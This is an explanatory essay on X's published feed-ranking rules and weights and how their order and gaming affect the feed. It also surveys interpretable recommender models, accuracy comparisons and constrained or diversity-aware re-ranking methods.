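On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes. One would improve X's predictions of how long people look at a post, and the other would identify posts that people read to the end. X did not say when the new models would take effect or how much weight they would have relative to existing signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

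The August formula already included viewing time, with a small weight of 0.004 per predicted second. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as the copied-link term adds to post A. A better model of viewing time could therefore reorder many feeds without any change to the published weights.

The weights also changed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who reads X's releases with the help of Claude, tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release. The first two changes each increased its magnitude by exactly 10%, which suggests that someone was adjusting it by hand in round percentages.

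A single weight has meaning only relative to the others, because multiplying every weight by the same amount would leave the order of posts unchanged. Mick describes the change as a larger penalty for "not interested", and that penalty did grow by 29%. But the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty fell from 86.4 times the weight of a like to 78.7 times. It grew relative to the weight on a copied link, which stayed at 20.

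### The rules that remain

The August code contains many rules besides the weights. The table lists the main ones, drawn mostly from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Age limits | Drop old posts, with limits that differ by source |
| Mutes and blocks | Drop posts from accounts the user has muted or blocked, and posts with muted words |
| Brazilian election filter | Removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazil's electoral law in 2026, and treats followed accounts differently |
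| Negative-score floor | Squeezes posts with a negative total into a narrow band just above zero |
| New-author boost | Can lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around place 15 or 16 |
| Author-diversity decay | Lowers the scores of further posts by the same author |
| Out-of-network factor | Multiplies strangers' posts by 0.75, and also replies and reposts from followed accounts |
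| Variety step | Favours high-scoring posts that differ from one another, with a setting of 0.65 for the balance |
| Mutual-follow bonus | Raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when user and author follow each other |

The decay follows a short formula:

multiplier(*k*) = (1 − *f*) × *d*ᵏ + *f*

Here *k* is the number of posts by the same author that the rule has already counted, *d* is the rate of decay and *f* is a floor. X sets *d* to 0.5 and *f* to 0.25. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25), the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. Later posts approach 25% without reaching it. Foreground Digital adds that the rule compares only posts in the same batch, so an author who spreads posts through the day may not trigger it.

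The mutual-follow bonus is a small part of the code but can have a large effect on the feed. If post A's author and reader follow each other, the bonus adds 15 × 0.02 = 0.30 to A's score, raising it from 0.167 to 0.467. Removing the report weight would change either post's score by less. The bonus adds little to a friend's post that the user is unlikely to answer. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, reported the change in July and thought it odd that X needed it.

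X's bonus relies on an assumption similar to the one Facebook made in 2018, that replies between people who know each other are a sign of a good feed. X has limited its reliance on that assumption in two ways. The bonus covers only original posts by mutual contacts, so a publisher with a million one-way followers has little to exploit. X also lowers a post's score for predicted reports, mutes and blocks.

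The part of the January claim about hand-engineered features concerns the model's inputs. helloai contrasts the 2023 system, which used hundreds of these features, with the new one, which X says learns what is relevant from users' histories. This is a real change, of the kind Meta made with HSTU. The published accounts disagree on one detail, however. X says the system relies entirely on sequences of user actions, while codepointer describes Phoenix as also receiving a post's current engagement figures, such as its number of likes.

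X's claim to have removed "most heuristics" is much harder to accept. Even the January code applied ten filters, then scored posts using hand-set weights, the author decay and a penalty for strangers' posts. After scoring, it applied visibility checks and kept only one post from each conversation. X may well have removed more rules than it kept, since the old system had so many. But the remaining rules determine which posts can appear, what each predicted action is worth and how much of the feed one author can fill. The January description would lead readers to expect few such rules.

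The longer list in August partly reflects better disclosure, and some of its rules may have been running all along. Others were new, such as the mutual-follow bonus, which X added six months after announcing that the heuristics were mostly gone. The election filter exists to comply with a statute, whose requirements a model cannot learn from likes and replies.

Removing a rule also doesn't remove the behaviour it might have produced. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk no longer needs to have a political slant written into the code, because a model trained on engagement can learn that anger keeps people on the platform. This is an argument about how a slant could arise, and only experiments on the feed can show whether one did.

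### When the order of rules matters

X applies its adjustments one after another, each to the result of the one before. The order often makes no difference. For example, multiplying a score by 0.625 and then by 0.75 gives the same result as the reverse order. But the order can matter when a rule depends on how posts compare with one another or on whether a score is positive.

The author decay is a rule of the first sort. Suppose it counts an author's posts from the highest score down, and a followed account has a reply that scores 0.12 and an original post that scores 0.10. In X's published order, the decay is applied before the factor of 0.75 for replies. The reply has the higher score, so it stays at 0.12, and the original post falls to 0.0625. The reply factor then lowers the reply to 0.09, which is still above the original post's score.

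Applying the two rules in the reverse order flips the result. The reply drops to 0.09 first, so the original leads with its full 0.10, and the decay then cuts the reply to 0.056. The rules and their numbers are the same in both versions. If X meant the 0.75 to favour original posts, its chosen order works against that aim in this case, which nobody could discover by reading either rule alone.

Multiplying a stranger's post's score by 0.75 is meant to penalize the post, but it would raise a negative score, for example from −0.10 to −0.075. X avoids this by applying the negative-score floor before the other adjustments. If an engineer moved the floor to the end, the discount would favor the least welcome posts.

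Further rules act after the ranking. The system shows 35 posts but selects 50, because visibility checks will remove some. Following the author switches off 26 of these checks, so one user may see a post that another never receives. If a check removes the first post in a conversation, the posts that depend on it can be removed too. Finally, the code may rearrange the ranked posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones.

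In a system with this many parts, even the company can struggle to explain a change in the feed. Two days after Hutchinson reported the mutual-follow bonus, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a fault in its recommendations that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow. Both changes would bring back posts from familiar accounts. If users saw more posts from friends that week, they could not work out from the published weights how much of the increase came from the bonus and how much from the repair.

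Rules with sensible aims can also conflict. X's formula rewards posts that are likely to get replies, but its spam system put a 30-day "fast reply spam" label on replies that came within seconds, which could catch people who were just having a quick conversation. According to Mick, X exempted large accounts, then, from 24 November, replies to posts that had mentioned the user by name, and, in the latest release, answers to someone who had replied to the user. A week earlier, X's own test had required the system to label those answers. The spam rule now has at least three exceptions, and a newcomer must know them all to predict what it does.

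### What happens once people know the rules

People adapt to rules that affect their audience, even without seeing the code. Publishers and political parties turned to outrage although Facebook had not published its point values, because they could see which posts did well. Secrecy may still slow this kind of learning.

Publishing a ranking system's rules helps people learn what it rewards faster and more exactly. Within two days of X's August release, Foreground Digital was advising readers to write posts that people would forward and to avoid videos under ten seconds, because the term for video viewing adds nothing to their score. Social Media Today told brands that the best way to reach more people was to aim for re-sharing. Much of this advice is harmless. For example, Foreground Digital suggests that a post should make sense without further reading, which most readers would welcome.

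The harm comes when people take the rewarded action without the interest it used to show. Copying a link has a weight of 20 partly because people rarely do it. If an author persuades followers to copy links as a favour, the model will learn to predict more copied links. If post A's predicted chance of a copied link rose from 0.2% to 1%, that term alone would grow from 0.04 to 0.20, more than A's whole original score. The weight would stay at 20 until someone at X noticed that copying a link no longer showed the same interest.

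X has begun to respond with more rules. Mick reports that on 19 November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off at first. By the latest release, the system was checking the labels of the top 200 posts for each feed. According to the description in the code, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post labelled as reply bait, and the same applies to shares and clicks. The code also includes a check for "copy link bait". The final switch is not public, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active, though he thought it likely.

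The labels may be a response to the August release, since the timing fits, but X may have planned them anyway, because bait is much older than the published weights. For example, the Facebook staff member who questioned the reaction weight had already mentioned clickbait.

In the example, labelling B would remove its reply term and lower its total from 0.111 to −0.189, and the negative-score floor would then put it at the bottom. If the system labelled A by mistake, A would lose 60% of its score. X's Grok model assigns the labels, so the short, readable rule "no points for bait" depends on a learned model, as the spam filter does.

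Fixed thresholds are easier to evade. The code Mick read also contains a disabled rule that would cut a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, which X treats as a sign of "negativity". A post with 80 reposts and 1,000 likes would be over the limit, but its author could get under it without changing the post by finding another 150 people to like it.

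## Models that people can read

X's published rules surround a neural network that nobody can read, so even a careful reader of the code often cannot tell why one post outranked another. Some recommenders avoid this problem by using scoring that people can read. Experts write every condition in some of these systems, while others are given only the general form of their rules and learn almost everything else from data.

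### Rules written by experts

A constraint-based recommender asks customers what they need and returns the products that meet every condition experts have written. It does not learn from behaviour. *Constraint-Based Recommender Systems*, by Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues, illustrates the approach with three financial products.

| Product | Expected return | Risk | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
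| Savings | 3% | Low | 1 year |
| Bonds | 5% | Medium | 5 years |
| Equity | 9% | High | 10 years |

Short-term investors can get only products with a minimum period under three years, medium-term investors only those with a minimum of at least three years but under six, and long-term investors only those with a minimum of six years or more. Customers who want little risk get only low-risk products, those who accept medium risk get low- or medium-risk products, and beginners never get high-risk products. A short-term investor who is a beginner and wants little risk therefore gets the savings product, and anyone can check that by hand.

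Reading the conditions also shows where they fail. A cautious customer who wants to invest for the long term gets no recommendation, because only equity has a long enough minimum period and its risk is too high. Savings might suit this customer, but the condition accepts only products with a long minimum period when it could also accept those with shorter ones. An expert can find this fault by reading the condition and fix it by changing one line. When no product fits, these systems can also suggest changes to the customer's answers. Someone who accepts medium risk and wants a long investment could get bonds by shortening the period, or equity by accepting more risk.

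Faults are harder to see when rules interact. Suppose one rule limits customers who accept high risk to long-term investments, and another limits long-term investors to requesting returns of 4–9%. Each rule looks sensible, but together they leave the system with nothing to recommend to a customer who accepts high risk and wants returns above 9%. Felfernig and colleagues describe software that runs the rules on experts' test cases and identifies the conflicting pair.

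Constraint-based systems suit purchases that people make rarely and can't easily undo. *Knowledge-based recommender systems* (Uta and Felfernig, 2024) gives the example of cars, which one person might buy ten years apart. By the second purchase, anything a learned ranker had learned about the buyer's taste could be out of date. A system that asks the buyer questions needs no history, and it can recommend a new product on its first day because the rules refer to the product's properties. However, specialists have to spend time turning experts' knowledge into rules and keeping the rules current.

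The advantage shrinks when people buy often. On records from a retailer of premium cigars, collaborative filtering was more accurate once it had ten or more ratings from a customer. In a separate comparison, using hard conditions to remove unsuitable products and a collaborative model to rank the rest gave the best results. Visitors to a travel site who used an interactive adviser were more than twice as likely to request a booking as those who didn't, though the adviser's users may already have been keener to book.

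### Rules learned by counting

A shop can also learn rules from its records by counting which items appear together. *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (2018) describes the simplest version, association rules between two items, which is the logic behind "customers who bought this also bought". The score depends only on the last item the user looked at:

score(*i*) = pairs of the last item with *i* / all pairs that include the last item

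Suppose three past visits included a tent. After the tent, one visitor looked at a sleeping bag, another at a sleeping bag and then a stove, and the third at a lamp and then a sleeping bag. The tent makes five pairs with other items, three of them with a sleeping bag, so the sleeping bag scores 0.6 and the stove and lamp 0.2 each. A variant counts only items that people viewed after the tent and gives half weight to an item viewed two steps later.

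Methods this simple can be hard to beat. *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (2019) compared twelve methods, six of them neural, on the same datasets. In most cases the best choice was a nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items from the most similar past visits. UHasselt's research project summary, *Interpretable rule-based recommender systems*, reports that association rules have also been competitive in recent independent evaluations, but gives no figures.

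### Rules trained like a neural network

Counting works for pairs, but there are far too many longer combinations, such as "A and not B", to count them all. Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations*, search for useful combinations by training a network whose units are rules.

Each rule has one weight per item, between −1 and 1. A weight above 0.5 adds the condition that the item is in the user's history, and a weight below −0.5 adds the condition that it is not. Items with weights in between do not affect the rule. With weights of 0.8 for film A, −0.7 for film B and 0.2 for film C, the conditions are "A" and "not B". Another learned number, the gate, determines whether "and" or "or" joins them. Using negative weights for "not" requires half as many weights as giving every item a second input for its absence.

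For a given user, each rule is either true or false. A film's score is the sum of the weights that the true rules give it, plus a constant. One user in the tests had records for *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. A rule that required all three added 0.87 to the score of *The Green Mile*, and a rule that required any one of four acclaimed dramas added 0.72. A true-or-false output doesn't change when a weight moves slightly, which makes training difficult, so the model uses a smooth approximation of the rules to work out how to adjust the weights. It still makes its predictions with the true-or-false rules.

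The rules are simple to read but easy to misinterpret, because Pan and colleagues treat every rating as a positive record, so one star counts the same as five. A rule that seems to mean "liked A and not B" also covers someone who hated A and has never heard of B.

Bartl, Innerebner and Lex (2025), in *Differentiable Fuzzy Neural Networks for Recommender Systems*, start instead from conditions that people have defined, such as "the film has a high average rating". Fuzzy logic lets a condition be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. "A and B" becomes *a* × *b*, "A or B" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and "not A" becomes 1 − *a*. The network learns how much each condition matters to each rule:

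rule = Π over conditions *j* of [1 − *w*(*j*) × (1 − *a*(*j*))]

Here *a*(*j*) is how true the condition is and *w*(*j*) is its learned weight. A condition with weight 0 has no effect, and one with weight 1 can make the whole rule false on its own. The model then joins its rules with "or". On artificial data with three planted rules, it recovered all three and gave almost no weight to a decoy condition about whether the user likes cookies.

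On MovieLens 1M, a public set of a million film ratings, one of the model's rules gave a weight of 0.636 to "high average rating" and 0.279 to "rated often". If the other 78 conditions are ignored, the rule gives 0.72 to a film with a high average rating but few ratings, and 0.36 to a film with many ratings but a low average. Bartl and colleagues print this rule as "high average rating and rated often", omitting every condition with a weight below 0.1. But twenty unmet conditions with weights of 0.05 each would together multiply the rule's value by 0.36, so the printed rule may predict the model's behaviour poorly.

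*Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version for news, which adds "not" and several layers. To get readable rules, the researchers dropped every connection with a weight below a threshold. They extracted six rules from a model of clicks at Ekstra Bladet. Three are true of every article, and the others amount to two requirements. An article must be less than a day old or belong to a category called "page 9", and it must not be between 30 minutes and an hour old. The first requirement makes sense, since readers want fresh news. The second is just as readable, but the researchers give no reason for it.

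### Scores that add up curves

Rules divide items into those that meet a condition and those that don't, which is a crude way to handle quantities like price. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score(item) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *x* is a feature of the item and each *f* is a curve the model has learned. *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses hotel search as an example. With invented figures, suppose the distance curve is flat at 1.0 up to half a kilometre, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 4.5 km. The price curve is flat at 0.6 up to €80, then falls in a straight line to 0 at €200. Hotel A, 1.5 km away at €140, scores 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05. Hotel B, 3.5 km away at €80, scores 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85. Anyone with the two curves can see why A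 ranks first, and that B could not catch up by cutting its price, because the price curve is flat below €80.

Zhuang and colleagues use facts about the user, such as device or region, to weight the other curves. Giving these facts their own curves would not personalise the ranking, because each would add the same amount to every hotel's score. If people on laptops care more about price, the weights might be 0.3 for distance and 0.7 for price, and hotel B would win by 0.495 to 0.435. On data from the Chrome Web Store, such weights raised NDCG@10 from 38.93 to 42.84 out of 100.

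A small neural network produces the curve for each feature, but a person only needs to read the resulting graphs. Zhuang and colleagues also replaced each curve with a few straight segments. On Web30K, a public set of web searches, this cut the time per search from 48 to 2 milliseconds and lowered NDCG@10 from 45.09 to 44.15.

An additive model cannot learn that a low price matters more when a hotel is far away, because that effect depends on two features at once. *ILMART* (Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues, 2022) allows a limited number of feature pairs. Each pair appears as a heat map alongside the curves, so people can still inspect every part of the model.

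### The cost in accuracy

Published comparisons give mixed support to the usual view, repeated in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026), that a transparent structure limits what a model can learn and makes its predictions worse. The table gives NDCG on a scale of 100, for the top 20 places in the first two rows and the top 10 in the others. Scores are comparable only within a row.

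| Readable model | Data | Its score | Opaque rival | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules (Pan and colleagues) | MovieLens 1M | 32.63 | Mult-VAE | 32.27 |
| Logical rules (Pan and colleagues) | Yelp reviews | 9.82 | Mult-VAE | 9.53 |
| Fuzzy rules (Bartl and colleagues) | MovieLens 1M | 23.3 | Matrix factorisation | 24.9 |
| Fuzzy rules (Innerebner and colleagues) | Ekstra Bladet | 56.64 | NRMS | 46.48 |
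| Fuzzy rules (Innerebner and colleagues) | Microsoft News | 33.55 | NRMS | 40.43 |
| Additive, with 46 pairs (Lucchese and colleagues) | Web30K | 49.55 | LambdaMART | about 52 |

The last row is the most informative, because Lucchese and colleagues tuned their own model and compared it with an optimised version of LambdaMART, a strong ranker that combines many decision trees. Without any pairs, the additive model scored 47.05, about five points behind. Adding the 46 pairs closed half the gap. But Web30K measures how well a model ranks search results, and search engines have informative features for every page. A recommender often has little more than a list of past clicks.

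Pan and colleagues report small wins over three rivals but don't describe how they tuned them. Bartl and colleagues say that full tuning is still to be done. Their fuzzy model, which has readable rules, scored 23.3 against 22.1 for NCF, a well-known neural recommender, but they took NCF's settings from its original paper. The fuzzy model scored lower than a formula that adds each film's usual deviation from the average rating to the user's own, which reached 24.6. The user's part is the same for every film, so this formula gives everyone the same ranking, and the fuzzy model therefore did worse on this test than a list with no personalisation.

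Much of the fuzzy model's large win at Ekstra Bladet probably came from its inputs. It received each article's age and its total views and clicks over the first seven days, totals that a live system would not yet have for a new story. NRMS normally works from headlines and reading histories. Kruse and colleagues got 52.19 from an NRMS model in a different test at the same newspaper, which also suggests that 46.48 was not the best NRMS could do. On the Microsoft data, which had fewer usable features, the fuzzy model lost to both NRMS and an ordinary decision tree.

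### Weak rivals in published research

Poor tuning of older methods can also make opaque models look better than they are. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found 26 papers that had introduced neural recommenders at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could rerun the experiments in 12. They repeated each of these experiments on the original data and tried 50 combinations of settings for every older method they added.

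Simple methods, mostly nearest-neighbour ones, beat eight of the 12 neural recommenders tested. When the comparison also included linear models and matrix factorisation, Mult-VAE was the only neural recommender that clearly beat the older methods, and it did so on only one dataset. NCF took four hours to train on MovieLens 1M, while EASE, a linear model, took 12 seconds and was more accurate.

The original papers reached a different conclusion largely because their authors tuned the new model carefully but barely tuned the older ones. In several papers, they also used the test data to decide when to stop training. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) also found untuned baselines in a newer group of neural papers and raised the concern that recent progress was quite limited. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed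 51 reproducibility papers and found that these also rely on a narrow set of datasets and algorithms.

A simple model isn't always readable, though. A nearest-neighbour system can explain a recommendation by showing the similar items or users behind it. Matrix factorisation is simple to train, but its hidden attributes have no names. The study therefore supports readable models most directly in the eight cases where the simplest methods won. It also shows a limitation of Pan and colleagues' result. They compared against Mult-VAE, a respectable rival, but left out linear models like EASE, which would have been a harder test.

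None of this shows that a nearest-neighbour method could replace the models that Meta or Kuaishou run in 2026. MovieLens 1M covers only 6,040 people, and large networks need far more data and computation to be worth using. Meta also measured its gains in live tests against a ranker already in use, so they are hard to attribute to weak academic baselines. But industry tests can also use weak baselines, as Kuaishou's first tests did when they compared OneRec with stale recommendations.

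These industrial tests also don't measure how much performance is lost by using a readable model, because they compared opaque models with each other. The live test at Ekstra Bladet comes closer: ZoRRO's one-line formula drew about 3% fewer clicks per recommendation than the neural network, on a site with far less data than a global platform.

### Rudin's argument

Companies that use an opaque model can add a second model to explain its decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) says this is a mistake when the stakes are high. She argues that the second model can't match the original perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. Even an explanation that predicts the right output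 may cite the wrong reason. For example, most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both, so an explanatory model could imitate the predictions using race and mislead a judge about how the original works.

Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as other models. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs, yet three short rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable results mattered more because they helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

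The point about explanations applies to recommenders, where "Because you watched this" may name a plausible cause that had little to do with the score. The point about accuracy is harder to transfer, because Rudin limits it mainly to data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. The newest industrial rankers work largely from long sequences of items and actions, in which a single video's code means nothing to a reader. The fuzzy news models fit this pattern, since they did well where the data offered good features and poorly where it did not. Rudin's argument also concerns high-stakes decisions, such as those in bail and medicine, whereas *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, counts online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which the field first developed.

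### When rules become unreadable

Another objection is that rules and curves are readable only in small numbers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that no type of model is inherently readable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, makes the same point with the extreme case of a single-unit network. Rudin partly agrees, citing evidence that people can handle only about seven things at once.

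*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work out its output, and decomposable if a person can understand each part separately, as with additive models. The financial example is simulatable. Lucchese and colleagues' search model, with 46 heat maps and curves for 79 features, is only decomposable. Pan and colleagues got their best results on MovieLens 1M with 2,000 rules, each with a weight for every one of 3,706 films, or 7.4 million weights in all. A patient reader could trace one recommendation through such a model but could not predict what it would recommend to the next user.

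Even a short ordered list of rules can mislead, because each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) therefore argues that quoting the rule that fired is not a full explanation. Designers can limit the length of rules, but small choices in training can also greatly affect it. When Innerebner and colleagues removed a training term that encourages rules to differ from one another, the extracted rule grew from 175 logical operators to 5,160, while accuracy barely changed.

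Little research has tested whether people are better at predicting what readable recommenders will recommend. Bartl and colleagues say they have not yet run a user study, and neither Pan and colleagues nor Innerebner and colleagues report one. Felfernig and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations and suggested repairs made people trust a recommender more and feel they knew more about the products, but people who feel better informed may not predict recommendations more accurately.

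The best evidence on readable models comes from outside recommendation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that behaved identically but differed in the number of inputs and in whether the workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few inputs predicted its output better. However, they were no better at following the model when it was right, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An editor who checks a news recommender by reading its rules could have the same difficulty.

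## Constraints on a learned ranker

An editor who wants local news in every feed can require each list to contain at least one local story and leave the scoring to the model. The editor can set this rule, and anyone can check a finished list against it, without understanding how the model scores stories. Engineers can also measure how much the rule lowers a list's total score by comparing the totals with and without it.

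### The price of a local story

Suppose a feed has three slots. Items A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two local items, D and E, score 0.6 and 0.5.

| Local items required | Best list | Total score | Cost of the last item required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 2.4 | |
| 1 | A, B, D | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | A, D, E | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Requiring one local item replaces C with D, which loses 0.1. Requiring two also replaces B with E, which loses another 0.3, three times the loss from the first replacement.

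In general, let *s*(*i*) be an item's score, let *x*(*i*) be 1 if the item is in the list and 0 if not, and let *a*(*i*) be 1 if the item is local and 0 if not. With *N* places and at least *m* local items, the problem is:

maximise Σ *s*(*i*) *x*(*i*), subject to Σ *x*(*i*) = *N* and Σ *a*(*i*) *x*(*i*) ≥ *m*

A maximum works the same way with the inequality reversed. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) caps the number of advertisements in a list this way, which also leaves far fewer lists to search.

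With five items, a person can compare every list. With hundreds of candidates there are too many, and engineers instead move the condition into the total. They credit a list with an amount λ for every local item beyond the minimum and charge it λ for every one it lacks:

Σ *s*(*i*) *x*(*i*) + λ [Σ *a*(*i*) *x*(*i*) − *m*] = Σ [*s*(*i*) + λ *a*(*i*)] *x*(*i*) − λ*m*

The last term is the same for every list, so it doesn't affect the choice. The problem reduces to ranking items by score after adding a bonus of λ to every local item. A bonus of 0.1 raises D to 0.7, tying it with C, and a bonus of 0.3 raises E to 0.8, tying it with B. If ties go to the local item, these are the smallest bonuses that bring in one and two local items, respectively.

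The same formula proves that no permitted list does better. A list that meets the condition is never penalized, so its adjusted total is at least as high as its real total. The highest adjusted total is therefore an upper limit on the real total of every permitted list. When two local items are required and the bonus is 0.3, the three highest adjusted scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 2.6. Subtracting λ*m* = 0.6 gives a limit of 2.0, which is the real total of A, D and E.

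This bonus is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it equals the score lost by requiring one more local item. It lets people compare conditions in the same unit. If requiring another local story lowers the score by 0.3 and requiring another post by a new creator lowers it by 0.05, an editor can ask whether the local story is worth six times as much.

Engineers can fix either the minimum or the bonus. A fixed minimum is a hard constraint, which every list must meet however much it lowers the total score. A fixed bonus is a soft constraint. It sets how much score an engineer will give up for each local item, and the number of local items can vary. On a slow day, the best local story might score only 0.4. A bonus of 0.1 would not be enough to get it onto the list, but a minimum of one local item would put it in place of C, lowering the total score by 0.3. X's multiplier of 0.75 for strangers' posts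 is also a soft constraint.

Constraints can also apply to many items at once. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that sets a minimum for total revenue and a range for how many items it may show. The solution assigns each item a value and compares it with a threshold. Items above the threshold appear, and items below zero do not. Those in between appear with a probability equal to their value divided by the threshold, so an item with a value of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.4 would appear 75% of the time. The live system uses a simpler yes-or-no version because the full one takes too long.

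When several conditions overlap, there may be no set of bonuses that produces exactly the best permitted list, so the system has to search for it. *Fast and Feasible* (2026) compares methods for doing this on a shopping platform that wants more advertising revenue without breaking its ranking constraints. On past searches, exact solvers raised revenue by 4.1% over the existing ranking, and a faster approximate method raised it by 2.6%. The fast method then ran for 14 days on about 56 million live searches and raised revenue by 2.0% (±0.4 percentage points) without breaking any constraint. The platform chose to maximise revenue, but the same mathematics applies whichever aim is the objective and whichever is the constraint.

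### Greedy re-ranking for diversity

A count works for local news because an item is local or it isn't. Variety is harder to count, since whether an item adds any depends on the rest of the list. Most systems therefore fill the list from the top and choose, for each place, the item with the highest value of

relevance(*i*) − β × overlap(*i*, items already placed)

where β sets how much variety matters. This is called greedy re-ranking because it never goes back to revise an earlier choice.

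Systems differ mainly in how they measure overlap. *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of the method. From 2021 Pinterest used a determinantal point process, which scores a pair of items as *L*₁₁*L*₂₂ − *L*₁₂², where *L*₁₁ and *L*₂₂ measure each item's relevance and *L*₁₂ measures their similarity. Two items with a relevance of 1 score 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9 and 0.96 if it is 0.2. A less relevant item can therefore be chosen over a near-copy of something already in the list.

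In early 2025 Pinterest switched to a method from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation*. It looks at a moving window of the feed, finds the main themes in it, and gives each candidate the value

*U*(*i*) = *f*(*r*(*i*)) − β Σ over themes *k* of *w*(*k*) × *u*(*k*, *i*)²

Here *f*(*r*) is the item's rescaled relevance, *u* is how strongly the item belongs to a theme, and *w* grows as the theme takes up more of the feed. Suppose a recipe has a relevance of 0.8 and belongs to the cookery theme with a strength of 0.8, and β is 0.5. When *w* is 0.5, the recipe's score is 0.64. After several more recipes have raised *w* to 1, its score falls to 0.48, and a travel photograph with a score of 0.6 ranks above it.

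Pinterest penalizes placing items close together when its quality signals mark them as needing caution. For each such item, the penalty adds 1/*d* for every other one placed *d* positions earlier, then multiplies the sum by a chosen coefficient. An item with one immediately before it and another three positions back has a penalty of (1 + 1/3) times the coefficient. This is what He and colleagues call "soft spacing". They prefer it to rigid spacing rules, which they found brittle.

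Instagram applies the same idea to notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes multiplying a notification's score by a demotion factor if its content, author or type resembles that of recent ones.

None of these formulas guarantees a minimum amount of variety. Candidates with high enough relevance scores can outweigh the penalty at every position, so a ranker that gives one theme very high scores can still fill the feed with it. A strict limit of two recipes in every ten posts would prevent that.

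### Calibration to a user's past interests

Calibration gives the list a target. Its usual example, which Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, take from the researcher Harald Steck's 2018 paper, is a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. About 70% of this viewer's recommendations should then be romances and 30% action films. The system chooses the list that maximises

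(1 − λ) × Σ *s*(*i*) − λ × Σ over genres *g* of *p*(*g*) log [*p*(*g*) / *q*(*g*)]

where *p* is the target share of each genre and *q* is its share of the list. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. In this formula, λ is a fixed weight that people choose.

For a list of ten with nine romances and one action film, the divergence is 0.154. With eight and two it is 0.028, and with seven and three it is zero. If λ is 0.5, replacing the ninth romance with a second action film is worth about 0.13 in score, but replacing the eighth with a third is worth only about 0.03. If each swap loses 0.05 in relevance, the system makes the first swap but not the second, leaving 20% action films against a target of 30%. A list with no action films would have an infinite divergence, so systems usually mix about 1% of the target into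 *q* to keep it finite.

Finding the best list takes too long, but Steck's greedy method always finds a list whose combined score is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Any particular genre may still be missing from that list.

Calibration keeps a user's smaller interests from being crowded out, but it can't introduce new ones. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that it can even reduce variety for someone whose history covers a single subject. A user's history is also a questionable target, since tastes change from year to year and over the course of a day.

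Spotify has therefore replaced the historical target with a learned one. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that uses the time of day, the device and the listener's past behaviour to choose a mix of music and podcasts for each visit to the home page. It picks the mix most likely to lead the listener to play something, but tries other mixes 1.5% of the time to keep learning. In an A/B test against a target based on the previous 90 days, listening time rose by 1.28%, the share of people who started something from the home page by 1.54%, and the rate at which people played the podcasts they were shown by 36.6%. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025.

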